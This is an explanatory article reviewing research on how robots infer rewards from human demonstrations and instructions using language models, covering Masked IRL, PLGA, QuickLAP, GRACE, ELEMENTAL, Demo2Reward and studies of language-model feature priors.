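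Masked IRL matched or beat LC-RL with either kind of mask, whether the user cared about one feature or all five. Its average performance over five runs was good with as few as five demonstrations per preference. To reach a win rate comparable to Masked IRL's, LC-RL needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average, and hard masking needed up to 33% more. The paper's abstract gives 4.7 as the maximum instead of the average, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

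The abstract also reports that Masked IRL outperformed earlier methods by up to 15%. This is compatible with the larger saving in data because win rates tend to level off as demonstrations accumulate. Once the curve is nearly flat, a small improvement can require a lot more data.

Masking helps less when most of the state is relevant. In the workshop paper, which used a simpler state with nine components, Hwang and colleagues trained a separate reward network for each preference. Masking helped most when the user cared about only one feature, and its advantage shrank as the number of features rose to five. Of the 242 possible preferences, 50 involve one or two features, 80 involve three, and 112 involve four or five. A household where people usually have one or two concerns at a time might therefore benefit more than the average over all preferences suggests.

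### Why hard masking failed with the language model's masks

With true masks, hard masking also beat LC-RL, but it did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially when there were more demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues write on their project page that hard masking's performance "degrades sharply when the masks are imperfect".

If a mask has a 1 where it should have a 0, the network receives an irrelevant component, which is no worse than LC-RL, where it receives all of them. If the mask has a 0 where it should have a 1, hard masking removes a component that the reward depends on. Hwang and colleagues think this second kind of error probably explains the failure. It would also explain why additional data didn't help. With few demonstrations, removing inputs prevents many accidental correlations, but with more demonstrations, the other methods can learn from a component that hard masking has removed.

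Some masks may have left out relevant components because the instructions were longer and covered several features. In a separate test with clear instructions about a single feature, GPT-4o's masks included every relevant component and erred only by including extra ones. Another possible weakness of hard masking is that zero is also a real coordinate. A network that receives zeros for the laptop's position can't distinguish an irrelevant laptop from one at the origin using those numbers alone.

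Soft penalties can also mislead when the language model's judgement is poor. LLM-Lasso uses a language model to score each variable's relevance, then applies a stronger lasso penalty to variables with low scores. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (Skinner, Guo and Li, 2026) tested this method with artificial scores of varying quality for 1,000 variables, only 20 of which mattered. With mediocre scores, LLM-Lasso's error was up to 1.64 times that of an ordinary lasso. In one of these tests, with 100 data points, it never selected a relevant variable that had received the lowest score.

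LLM-Lasso adjusts its reliance on the scores by checking predictions on held-out data, but Skinner and colleagues suspect that this check can fail when the scores are moderately good. Their alternative starts with a 50% probability that the scores are worthless and updates it using the data. When the scores were random, it did about as well as a method without scores. A similar approach might suit Masked IRL, which uses the same λ whether GPT-4o's mask for an instruction is good or bad.

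### Tests on a real arm

For the physical test, two experts guided a robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences, with two in each of 12 arrangements of the objects. (MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, a news article about the project, mentions only 50 demonstrations.) This time the researchers tested the networks on new preferences without further training.

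The researchers measured regret by comparing the test trajectory that each learned reward scored highest with the best one under the true reward. Masked IRL's average regret was 59.4% lower than LC-RL's with true masks and 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks. GPT-4o's mistakes therefore raised regret by about 36% relative to the true masks, but most of the benefit remained. Masked IRL also had a higher win rate than LC-RL and hard masking.

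In another test, Hwang and colleagues added noise to the irrelevant components and measured how much each reward varied. Masked IRL's reward varied least. This confirms that the penalty worked as intended, but it is little evidence that the robot behaves better, because the test measures almost exactly what the masking loss trains the network to reduce. The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing a reward by ten reduces its variance by a factor of 100 without changing which trajectory scores highest.

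The project page compares the methods on the instruction "Stay close to the table surface and away from the human's face". LC-RL often failed to do both at once. Hard masking did better but was still sensitive to errors in the mask. Masked IRL kept the cup low, upright and away from the face.

The regret figures are the strongest evidence from the real arm because they measure the quality of the robot's choices. But the case they cover is fairly safe, since the experts acted out preferences the researchers had given them and the learned reward only had to choose from an existing set of trajectories. The test therefore can't show whether masking would prevent failures like the spinning arm in Reacher, which arose when the robot was free to search for new behaviour.

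## What if the instruction is as ambiguous as the demonstration?

Masked IRL derives its mask from the instruction, so a vague instruction makes the mask vague too. If someone only says "stay away", GPT-4o can't determine whether the laptop or the person matters. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a step before masking, in which a language model uses the demonstration to fill in what the speaker left out.

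The tests covered two kinds of omission. Some commands, such as "stay away" or "stay close", leave out the object. Others leave out the relation, such as "table", which could mean that the robot should stay near the table or away from it.

### How words and movement complete each other

In the original cup scene, the laptop and the person are on the same side, and the demonstrated curve avoids both. When they are on opposite sides, the shortest path runs midway between them, and path A bends away from the laptop and towards the person. On its own, this bend could mean "avoid the laptop", "stay near the person" or both. The table shows what each vague command means once the robot has also seen path A.

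| Command | Same side, curved path | Opposite sides, path A |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay away" | from the laptop or the person | from the laptop |
| "Laptop" | stay away from it | stay away from it |
| "Person" | stay away from them | stay close to them |

If the instruction omits the relation, it is easier to infer than an omitted object, because the robot only has to check whether the demonstration moved towards the named object or away from it. To identify an omitted object, the robot needs a scene in which the distances to the objects change differently.

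In Masked IRL, GPT-5 does this comparison. It receives the instruction, the demonstration, the shortest path between the same two points and a description of the scene. It is prompted to explain the difference between the paths, as ALGAE does, and to return one or two full commands that keep the speaker's wording. GPT-4o then writes a mask for each command.

The reward network also trains on the full commands, which matters when the relation is missing. "Stay close to the table" and "stay away from the table" need the same mask because both depend on the same components. But if two people with opposite preferences both say only "table", the network must give them the same reward because their instructions are identical, even though their demonstrations call for opposite rewards.

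When GPT-5 returns two commands, the program pairs the demonstration with each, though the person may have meant only one. The extra pairing may do little harm, because the curve in the original scene is a reasonable demonstration of avoiding either object.

### What clarification added

Hwang and colleagues tested six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. They paired each preference with ten demonstrations and both kinds of vague command. Each preference involved only one feature because leaving several objects out of a command produces unnatural sentences.

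Averaged over five rounds, 76.4% of GPT-5's answers contained the right command. Random guessing would be right a third of the time for a missing object and half the time for a missing relation, or about 42% overall if both are equally common. The answers contained 1.12 commands on average, so about 12% offered two. Since about 24% lacked the right command, at least one answer in nine was a single wrong command, with no sign that GPT-5 had considered an alternative.

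The researchers also compared GPT-4o's masks with the correct ones. Precision is the share of components marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant components that the mask includes. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
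| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Clarifying the ambiguous instructions raised F1 by 16.9% in relative terms, which closed about half the gap between ambiguous and clear instructions. All of the gain came from precision. Recall fell slightly, by about as much as chance variation between rounds could explain, although the paper states that clarified instructions improved every measure.

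A small fall in recall would make sense, because a wrong clarification can exclude the object the person cares about. Suppose the person wants the robot to avoid the laptop but only says "stay away", and GPT-4o marks the positions of the gripper and all three objects. That mask has ten components, including the six that matter, so precision is 0.6 and recall is 1. If GPT-5 wrongly completes the command as "stay away from the person", the mask has six components and only the gripper's three are right, so precision and recall are both 0.5. The risk of excluding a relevant object is another reason to prefer soft masking.

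On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL, the baseline without masks, trained on ambiguous instructions. The two differ in both method and instructions, so we can't attribute the whole gain to clarification. Clarification improved the win rate of all three methods on new preferences, including LC-RL, which suggests that it helps even without a mask.

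The 21.4% is also likely to be optimistic. Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained the reward networks on the most accurate round. A robot in a home has no answer key for picking the best round. (The 76.4% is an average over all five rounds, so this choice doesn't affect it.)

The prompt makes the task easier too. Its examples include a command that is just an object's name and several versions of "Stay away", which are almost the same as the test commands. One example explains how to decide between the table and the laptop when the robot's path goes high over both. The prompt also lists the only three objects the person could mean. GPT-5 might do worse with a remark such as "careful with that" in a crowded kitchen.

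The method leaves some evidence unused, because GPT-5 interprets each of the ten demonstrations of a preference separately. If each interpretation were right 75% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over ten would be right more than 90% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since GPT-5 may misread the same scene the same way each time. Comparing the demonstrations with one another, as Merker and colleagues' robot does, could still help.

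### When the instruction leaves out the preference altogether

A complete command can still omit something important. Suppose a person says "throw away the can" and steers the robot straight across a shirt on the floor but around an electric drill. The command doesn't explain the detour. Peng and colleagues built preference-conditioned language-guided abstraction (PLGA), the earlier system mentioned above, for such cases.

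1. The robot looks for two demonstrations of the same command in which the paths differ clearly but the objects relevant to the command are the same.
2. GPT-4 receives a list of what the two scenes have in common and what differs, and learns that the person behaved differently. It proposes preferences that could explain the change, such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a confidence score. The scores add up to 1.
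3. If the scores favour one preference clearly enough, the robot adopts it. Otherwise, it asks the person.
4. GPT-4 decides which kinds of object matter, given the command and the preference, and the robot hides everything else from its camera image.

The third step measures uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one preference has most of the probability and high when it is spread out. With natural logarithms, scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, and three equal scores have an entropy of 1.10. Peng and colleagues set the threshold at 1.0, so the robot would ask only in the second case. An even split between two preferences has an entropy of 0.69, so on this scale the robot would pick one without asking.

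PLGA learns a policy by imitating the demonstrations instead of inferring a reward. Its method for finding a hidden preference could also work for rewards, which Peng and colleagues suggest as a next step. GPT-4 receives only the starting scenes and the fact that the behaviour changed, not the paths, so it couldn't distinguish a wide detour from a narrow one, or avoiding an object from seeking it out.

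The first experiments used a simulated arm that picked up, placed or swept objects, with nine hidden preferences such as choosing ripe tomatoes or avoiding hot stoves. For each preference, the robot saw ten demonstrations with the relevant object or property present and ten without. PLGA tended to succeed more often than a version that used only the command and one that learned by imitation from the raw images, but the advantage was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences. Most of these preferences are common, so GPT-4 could guess them from general knowledge.

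A study with 12 people covered preferences that were more personal, such as a favourite food. GPT-4's scores had higher entropy for these than for the common ones, as they should. However, Peng and colleagues chose the threshold of 1.0 after seeing this difference, so they didn't test it on new cases. The participants described their preferences in words and edited a list of relevant features directly. They found that describing was much less frustrating and took less effort, and their ratings of how well the two approaches worked didn't differ significantly. Policies trained with their descriptions succeeded more often than policies trained without asking them. Since everyone gave a description, the study shows that the answers are useful but not that the robot asks at the right times.

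Peng and colleagues also tried PLGA on Spot, a robot. After demonstrations of avoiding a drill, the robot avoided a laptop it had never seen in training. Most failures occurred because the vision software found an object but couldn't describe it properly.

### Weighing vague words against a correction

Masked IRL and PLGA both turn the language model's interpretation into a definite command or preference before the robot learns from it. QuickLAP, which Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, built for people who correct a robot while it is moving, keeps a measure of how clear the words were. A driver might nudge the steering wheel and shout "Stay away!" when the car is near both a traffic cone and a puddle. One language model marks the features that the words could refer to. Another suggests how much each feature's weight should change and gives its confidence. The update for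 each weight is

change in weight = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

Here ΔΦ (delta phi) is how much the nudge changed the feature, and μ (mu) is the change in weight that the language model suggests. σ² (sigma squared) is the uncertainty of the words, which is large when the language model's confidence is low. Λ (capital lambda) is the weight's resistance to change, which is low for features the words may refer to and high for the rest.

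Suppose the nudge gives a ΔΦ of 2 for the cone, the language model suggests a change of 1, and Λ is 1. If the driver says "stay away from the cone" and σ² is 0.1, the cone's weight changes by 1.09, close to the language model's suggestion. If the driver only says "be careful" and σ² is 10, the weight changes by 1.91, so the nudge mostly determines the change. For an unmentioned feature with a Λ of 100 and no suggested change, the same nudge changes the weight by only 0.02.

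In a simulated drive past a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.594 with nudges alone, 0.303 when the words were used only to select which weights the nudges could change, and 0.076 with the full method. A version that used only the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full method across the simulations, partly because the model's input still included what the nudges had changed.

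In a study with 15 non-experts at a steering wheel, the full method had a significantly lower error than words or nudges alone. People often said things like "move to the right lane", which don't correspond to any feature the robot uses. One participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and the uncertainty in the formula limited the effect of this mistake. The participants were copying a driving style that the researchers had shown them, so the study did not test whether the method can discover people's own preferences.

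A person's actions can also clarify a vague instruction. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps with cooking. If someone asks for "a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water, the robot judges pasta more likely and fetches some. It asks about the sauce only if its uncertainty outweighs a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after it asks a question and then falls. In cooking tasks, the robot made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only words or only actions. However, it infers which dish the person is making and doesn't learn a reward.

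### How much behaviour can reveal

A language model may name the right preference because it inferred it from the demonstrations, or because most people have that preference. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by giving models vague instructions, such as "prepare an apple", with and without three simulated demonstrations by the same user. GPT-5.5 received exact written records of the actions, while Gemini-3.1-Pro received video. The table shows how often each model named the right preference.

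| Model and type of preference | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, where things go and how to handle them | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5, order of tasks | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, where things go and how to handle them | 63.3% | 31.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, order of tasks | 52.1% | 14.3% |

The demonstrations added only about ten percentage points to GPT-5.5's accuracy on the first type of preference, where it got most answers right from general knowledge. They added almost sixty for the order of tasks, where general knowledge helps little. A high score for clarification therefore means little unless the model is also tested without demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues' comparison with ambiguous instructions partly provides such a test for the masks, but they don't report how often GPT-5 would complete a command correctly from the words alone.

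Xu and colleagues also found that stating the preference before acting on it helps, as Masked IRL does. For the first type of preference, GPT-5.5's plans needed an average of 6.07 changes to match the correct plan when the model planned directly from the demonstrations. The average fell to 2.41 when the model named the preference first, and to 0.14 when the researchers gave it the true preference. Most of the error therefore came from mistakes in working out what the user wanted.

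Results are much worse when the behaviour is less informative. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 400 household scenes in which a person does part of a task and then asks the robot for something. Prompted to infer the person's goal before choosing actions, GPT-5 found the right object 81% of the time when the request was unambiguous, 18% when it had to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions, and 7–8% at two harder levels. Adding generated pictures and descriptions of the scene made no significant difference, probably because they contained no new information.

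These figures aren't directly comparable with the 76.4% in Masked IRL. There, GPT-5 had only three objects to choose from, and it saw a complete demonstration next to the path the robot would otherwise have taken. In the household scenes, it saw an unfinished task and no comparison path. At the hardest level, some requests were impossible to settle without knowing the person's tastes, and the test didn't let the robot ask.

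## Can demonstrations choose among rewards that a language model has written?

In most of the methods so far, several rewards fit the demonstrations, and a language model narrows them down. Some researchers instead have a language model write candidate rewards as short computer programs, then use the demonstrations to choose which one the robot keeps.

For the coffee cup, the model might write one program that returns the distance to the laptop and another that returns the distance to the person. The owner can read either program and correct a mistake in it, which is hardly possible with the thousands of numbers in a neural network. The idea of inferring readable rewards from examples is older than this use of language models, and *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) cites a version from 2022.

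Language models also tend to write rules that people would find sensible. A model is unlikely to write a reward such as (2, −1), which sends hot coffee towards a person. This tendency acts as a prior, although nobody calculates it. The demonstrations may still not distinguish between the model's programs, since the laptop program and the person program fit the original scene equally well.

### How GRACE searches for a program

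*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, infers reward programs with evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate programs, changes them and retains the best.

1. The demonstrations serve as positive examples, and trajectories from an agent that acts at random serve as negative ones. A language model reads some of them and writes the first reward programs in Python.
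2. GRACE calculates each program's fitness, which is high if the program gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the negative ones.
3. It picks programs to change, with probability proportional to the exponential of their fitness.
4. For each of these, the language model receives the code, some states that the program scored badly and the rewards it gave them. The model then writes a corrected version, which is called a mutation. It can also write a debugging function, whose output goes into later prompts.
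5. GRACE keeps the fittest of the old and new programs and returns to the second step. The published settings are a population of 20 and 100 generations.
6. If the demonstrations and random trajectories aren't enough, an agent trains on the best program by reinforcement learning. Its trajectories join the negative examples, and the search continues.

The fitness formula comes from an earlier method, adversarial IRL (AIRL):

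fitness = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over negative states

D = exp(reward) / (exp(reward) + π)

Here π is the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action, and D estimates the probability that a state came from the expert. Suppose each cup path is a single state, the curve is the positive example, the straight path is the negative one, and π is 0.5. Adding a constant to the reward changes the fit, unlike in maximum entropy IRL, so the programs below subtract 2 from each distance. The last column adds another negative example, path B from the scene with the objects on opposite sides, which passes close to the laptop and far from the person.

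| Program | Fitness, original examples | Fitness with path B added |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop − 2 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Distance to person − 2 | −0.72 | −1.38 |
| Always 0 | −1.50 | −1.50 |

The laptop and person programs tie on the original examples. The sixth step could break the tie, because an agent trained on the person program would take path B in the new scene, and this path would then count against that program. But GRACE labels the agent's trajectories as negative without checking whether they were good. If the owner cared only about people, path B would be the right choice but would still count against the correct program.

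Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE received no description or source code of the environment in their experiments. But each reward program takes the agent's instruction, such as "the red ball", as an input, and the language model is prompted to write code that handles variations in the instruction. GRACE therefore infers the goal from both words and demonstrations, as Masked IRL does.

### GRACE in mazes, on a phone and with simulated bodies

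BabyAI is a set of small grid mazes in which an agent follows instructions such as "open the red door". The demonstrations came from a program that solves the mazes optimally, and only the last state of each one, where the task is complete, counted as positive. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on three kinds of reward: the true reward, the reward program GRACE had found, and the output of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a neural network to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's. GRACE used 8 demonstrations per task, while GAIL used 2,000. The table gives the agents' success rates.

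| BabyAI levels | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 existing levels | 74% | 54% | 81% |
| One agent for many tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |
| New level: open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| New level: place an object between two others | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| New level: move two balls to opposite rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on GRACE's reward can work better than training on the true reward because the true reward is given only for success, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress. One of these programs gives 100 for facing the target and otherwise 1 / (1 + distance). An agent that stands next to the target but faces away gets 0.5 per step, or 50 over a full 100-step episode, so finishing the task still gives more reward. An earlier version of this program gave the full 100 to any agent next to the target, and the search corrected it.

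Sapora and colleagues built the three new levels because the existing ones might have been in the training data of GPT-4o, the language model they used. Results on the new levels are much weaker. On two of them, agents rarely or never succeeded even with the true reward, so those results provide little evidence about GRACE's reward. On the third, GRACE's agent succeeded less than half as often as the agent with the true reward.

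Yet GRACE's programs ranked held-out examples perfectly on every BabyAI level, including that one. (The paper reports this as a fitness of 1.0, but its fitness formula can't exceed zero, so the figure must be how often expert states outrank negative ones.) As in the experiments by Tien and colleagues, a perfect test score didn't guarantee good behaviour. On a level with two doors, GRACE often proposed a program that ignored the order in which the agent had to open them. On the level with two balls, it sometimes wrote a program that rewarded the agent for picking up both and dropping them anywhere. The negative examples probably didn't include such mistakes, because a random agent rarely gets far enough to make them. Sapora and colleagues say that one relevant negative trajectory would fix these errors.

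In the phone experiment, the demonstrations came from people using Android's Clock app. There were 12 for setting a timer and 8 each for running and pausing a stopwatch, and a fifth of them were held back for testing. About 800 negative trajectories came from other apps, so a program could reject them just by checking whether the Clock app was open. The language model could also label some of the expert's states as unnecessary for the task, which makes the test stricter but relies on the model's own labels. GRACE again ranked the held-out examples perfectly. The paper reports the trained agents' results only as a learning curve averaged over three Clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone.

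The timer program gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the right digits in order, and 100 when all the digits match. According to a comment in the code, matching digits count as success even if the timer hasn't started. An owner who wants a running timer could find that line and change it.

The last experiment used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which bodies learn to move. Here the sixth step ran ten times per task, and each task took about 2,000 language model calls. The table shows average returns over five runs and the number of demonstrations for the comparison methods.

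| Body | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE clearly beat GAIL with 10 demonstrations. With 200, both neural-network methods did better than GRACE on the humanoid, although Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE matched or outperformed the baselines on all tasks. They suspect that the language model struggles with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state.

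The published Hopper program is also less readable than the timer program, because it refers to the parts of the state only by number. One line adds twice the smaller of zero and component 0 to the reward, and the comment describes this as a bonus for negative values. If component 0 is −1, the line adds −2, so it's a penalty. A reader who trusted the comments would misunderstand the reward, even though agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards did almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

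### ELEMENTAL: written features, fitted weights

The Hopper program has a dozen hand-picked multipliers, such as 2, 3 and 0.5. According to *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025), language models are better at naming what matters than at choosing such numbers. Their system leaves the numbers to IRL. ALGAE divides the work in the same way but shows its language model lists of numbers, while ELEMENTAL shows pictures to GPT-4o, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images).

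1. GPT-4o receives the code that defines the robot's state, a description of the task and images of a demonstration. It writes a Python function that calculates several features.
2. All the features start with equal weights, and a policy trains on the resulting reward. The program then adjusts the weights by maximum entropy IRL, using the policy's behaviour to estimate what the current weights predict, and trains the policy further. It does this five times.
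3. GPT-4o receives the average of each feature in the demonstrations and in the policy's behaviour, together with the weights. It can rescale, rewrite, drop or add features before the fit starts again. The published experiments used three rounds.

In one example, a humanoid learned to run. GPT-4o first proposed forward speed, uprightness and heading as reward features. Their fitted weights were 0.69, −0.11 and −0.20, because the policy was slower than the demonstrator but more upright and better aligned. The policy ran at a speed of 4.0, compared with 5.7 in the demonstration, and fell after about 690 of 1,000 steps on average. GPT-4o then rescaled the features and added sideways speed. In the next round, the policy ran at 5.0 and lasted about 930 steps, and the weight on uprightness was positive.

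Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine simulated robot tasks, using five demonstrations per task from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. They compared it mainly with EUREKA, in which a language model writes the whole reward, including the weights, without seeing any demonstrations. Both systems used GPT-4o, and the scores are the best of three runs.

The claimed 42.3% improvement in task success is the average relative improvement over EUREKA. Results on individual tasks ranged from 36% worse for a quadcopter to 107% better for a robot hand, with a median of 24% better. On another robot hand, EUREKA never produced a reward that ran, and Chen and colleagues counted this as a 100% improvement. Without that task, the average is 35%. The tasks are scored on different scales, so none of these figures is a difference in success rates.

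The claim of 41.3% better generalisation comes from one simulated robot, the four-legged Ant, in four settings.

| Setting | EUREKA | ELEMENTAL | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.88 | 8.49 | 23% |
| Numbers in the state reversed | 5.96 | 8.47 | 42% |
| Weaker gravity | 4.39 | 5.89 | 34% |
| Running backwards | 5.62 | 9.30 | 65% |

The average includes the unmodified task, which lowers it. Averaging the scores over the three runs instead of taking the best gives an improvement of about 73%, but EUREKA's runs varied enormously. "Generalisation" here means handling a task that GPT-4o probably hadn't seen in its training data. The cup example raises a different problem, which is whether a reward learned in one setting works in another.

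Since EUREKA had no demonstrations, these comparisons can't separate the benefit of the demonstrations from that of the division of labour. GPT-4o's features clearly matter, because without them IRL scored only 0.88 on the Ant task and failed on most of the others. About 80% of ELEMENTAL's first drafts ran without errors, compared with less than half of EUREKA's, which suggests that features are easier to write than complete rewards. The pictures had a less consistent effect. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o images of a failing robot but still gave IRL the good demonstrations, scores fell on most tasks but rose on the simplest one. ELEMENTAL averaged 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for EUREKA.

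### Demo2Reward: tuning an instruction instead of a program

Reward programs work badly when the robot sees only images. Sapora and colleagues give the example of "navigate to the cat", since "cat" is hard to define in code. A vision-language model can recognise a cat, so an engineer can give it a video and an instruction, ask whether the robot has succeeded, and use the answer, 1 or 0, as the reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Demo2Reward, which uses demonstrations to help choose the wording of the instruction.

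Demo2Reward starts with a generic instruction, such as "Push a mug under a coffee machine", and a few successful demonstrations. A person labels each frame according to whether the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at every possible frame, so most clips show an unfinished task. A vision-language model judges all the clips. Another one, the meta-critic, receives the instruction, the error rates, a demonstration and five mistakes, then rewrites the instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the new wording if it scores better on

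score = share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

False positives, meaning rewards for unfinished tasks, matter most because reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward. Suppose the judge gives a reward every time the robot merely lifts a can, and the robot's full attempts to put the can in its container succeed half the time. Lifting the can earns 1 per episode and a full attempt earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to lift the can and stop. A false negative only withholds reward from a success. If the judge never rewards lifting but misses 31% of successes, lifting earns 0 and a full attempt earns about 0.34, so the robot still learns the right task, though more slowly.

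These rates resemble those measured on a task with a can. With the original instruction, the judge recognised every finished clip but also rewarded 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With the tuned instruction, it recognised 68.8% of the finished clips and rewarded no unfinished ones. The score rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that always led to the answer 0 would score almost as high, at 1.000, although a robot could learn nothing from it. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers from such an instruction, so they run the search ten times, with 100 rewrites each, and keep the best result.

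Demo2Reward used three demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on a real robot arm. On four simulated tasks, robots trained with it succeeded more often than those trained with other rewards from vision-language models, by up to 40% compared with the untuned judge. Even robots trained with the true reward peaked at success rates of only about 60–80%. On another task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, the tuned judge recognised only 6.7% of clips showing the finished task, but the robot still learned better than with the original instruction. The real arm's task was to put a lid on a pot. Averaged over three runs, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the untuned judge and similar to that of an arm trained on a hand-written success test.

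The tuned instructions also contain spurious correlations. The one for the mug requires "a small green dot" near the machine's spout. One for closing a box requires that the box be "visibly lifted off the table", which has nothing to do with closing it. Gumbsch and colleagues say that similar oddities, such as calling a blue stick red, suit the way the model perceives the scene. They acknowledge that instructions could overfit to a few demonstrations if the visual conditions change. The examples also come only from successful attempts, so an instruction can pass without being tested on a failure, such as a lid that fell on the floor. Anyone can read these instructions and object to the green dot, but deleting it might make this particular judge less accurate.

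### Choosing without demonstrations

Other systems select among rewards written by a language model, but without demonstrations. EUREKA trains a policy on each candidate and compares the policies using a success measure defined by a person. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that EUREKA's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. It also describes Text2Reward, which revises its rewards after human feedback. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, have the language model derive the success measure from a description of the task, so a misunderstanding could affect both the rewards and the measure used to compare them. Some systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compare stretches of behaviour using critic programs, which a language model also writes. Wu, Zheng and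 colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, briefly train copies of the same policy on different rewards and rank the rewards by how well the copies do on the task. They found that these rankings are unreliable while the policy is weak, because it hasn't reached the situations in which the rewards differ.

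## How far can a language model's judgement of what matters be trusted?

All these methods depend on a language model's judgement of what matters to a person. Most of the robot experiments measured how well the whole system worked, which makes it hard to tell how good that judgement was. Prediction tasks test it more directly, because researchers can compare the model's judgement with the data.

### Judging features by their names

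In *LMPriors*, Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) tested how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could select features for a classifier. They mixed the features of two unrelated datasets, one on breast cancer and one from a census, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.1%. GPT-3 then judged each feature from its name and a short description. When the classifier used only the features GPT-3 picked, its accuracy returned to 89.4%.

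Another experiment used GPT-3's judgement as part of a reward. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal, and the ordinary reward had no penalty for stepping into water. GPT-3 rated each distance from the water as good, neutral or bad, and the ratings became a bonus or penalty. The average number of steps into water during training fell from 8,278 to 2,917. However, the prompt stated that the robot wasn't waterproof, so GPT-3 had little to infer.

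*LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) gave language models only the names of the features and a description of what to predict. The features GPT-4 selected often did about as well as those selected by the lasso, which uses the training data. *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (Li, Tan and Liu, 2024) compared selection from descriptions with selection from numerical samples, and also found that descriptions worked well.

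Jeong and colleagues point out that this is surprising, since two datasets can have the same feature names and completely different contents. Similarly, two owners may both have a laptop, a table and a mug but want different things from the robot. A language model that sees only the names has no basis for treating the owners differently. High accuracy in these tests therefore shows that a model can identify what usually matters, but a robot still needs an instruction or a demonstration to learn what matters to its owner.

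In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The models guessed each weight before seeing any data. When the researchers replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude guessed zero for every weight, so its useful guesses had come from the names.

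A model might have memorized a well-known dataset. To rule this out, Zou and Liu collected New York house sales from May and June 2026, too recent to be in the models' training data. With 20 sales to learn from, Gemini's guesses lowered the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard method, but with 100 sales the advantage disappeared.

They also made up three problems from formulas in physics and economics, and described each situation to Gemini without giving the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant weight right and gave every irrelevant feature a weight of exactly zero, but the sizes of the weights were wrong. This supports the choice in ALGAE and ELEMENTAL to learn the weights from the demonstrations.

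Feature names can also mislead the model. When Zou and Liu kept the names but shuffled the descriptions, Gemini's guesses hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems. If an engineer carelessly names a component of the robot's state, an accurate description may not correct the model's guess.

### Mistakes that repeat

Averaging several guesses improves accuracy when their errors are random, but language models appear to repeat the same errors, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors in different sets of guesses, where 1 would mean the same pattern of errors every time. This held for repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from different companies. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, and a program that treated the 20 as independent evidence reported very high confidence in the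 shared mistake.

*GIFT* had its language model match each new object ten times and kept the most common answer, which removes occasional errors but not errors the model makes repeatedly.

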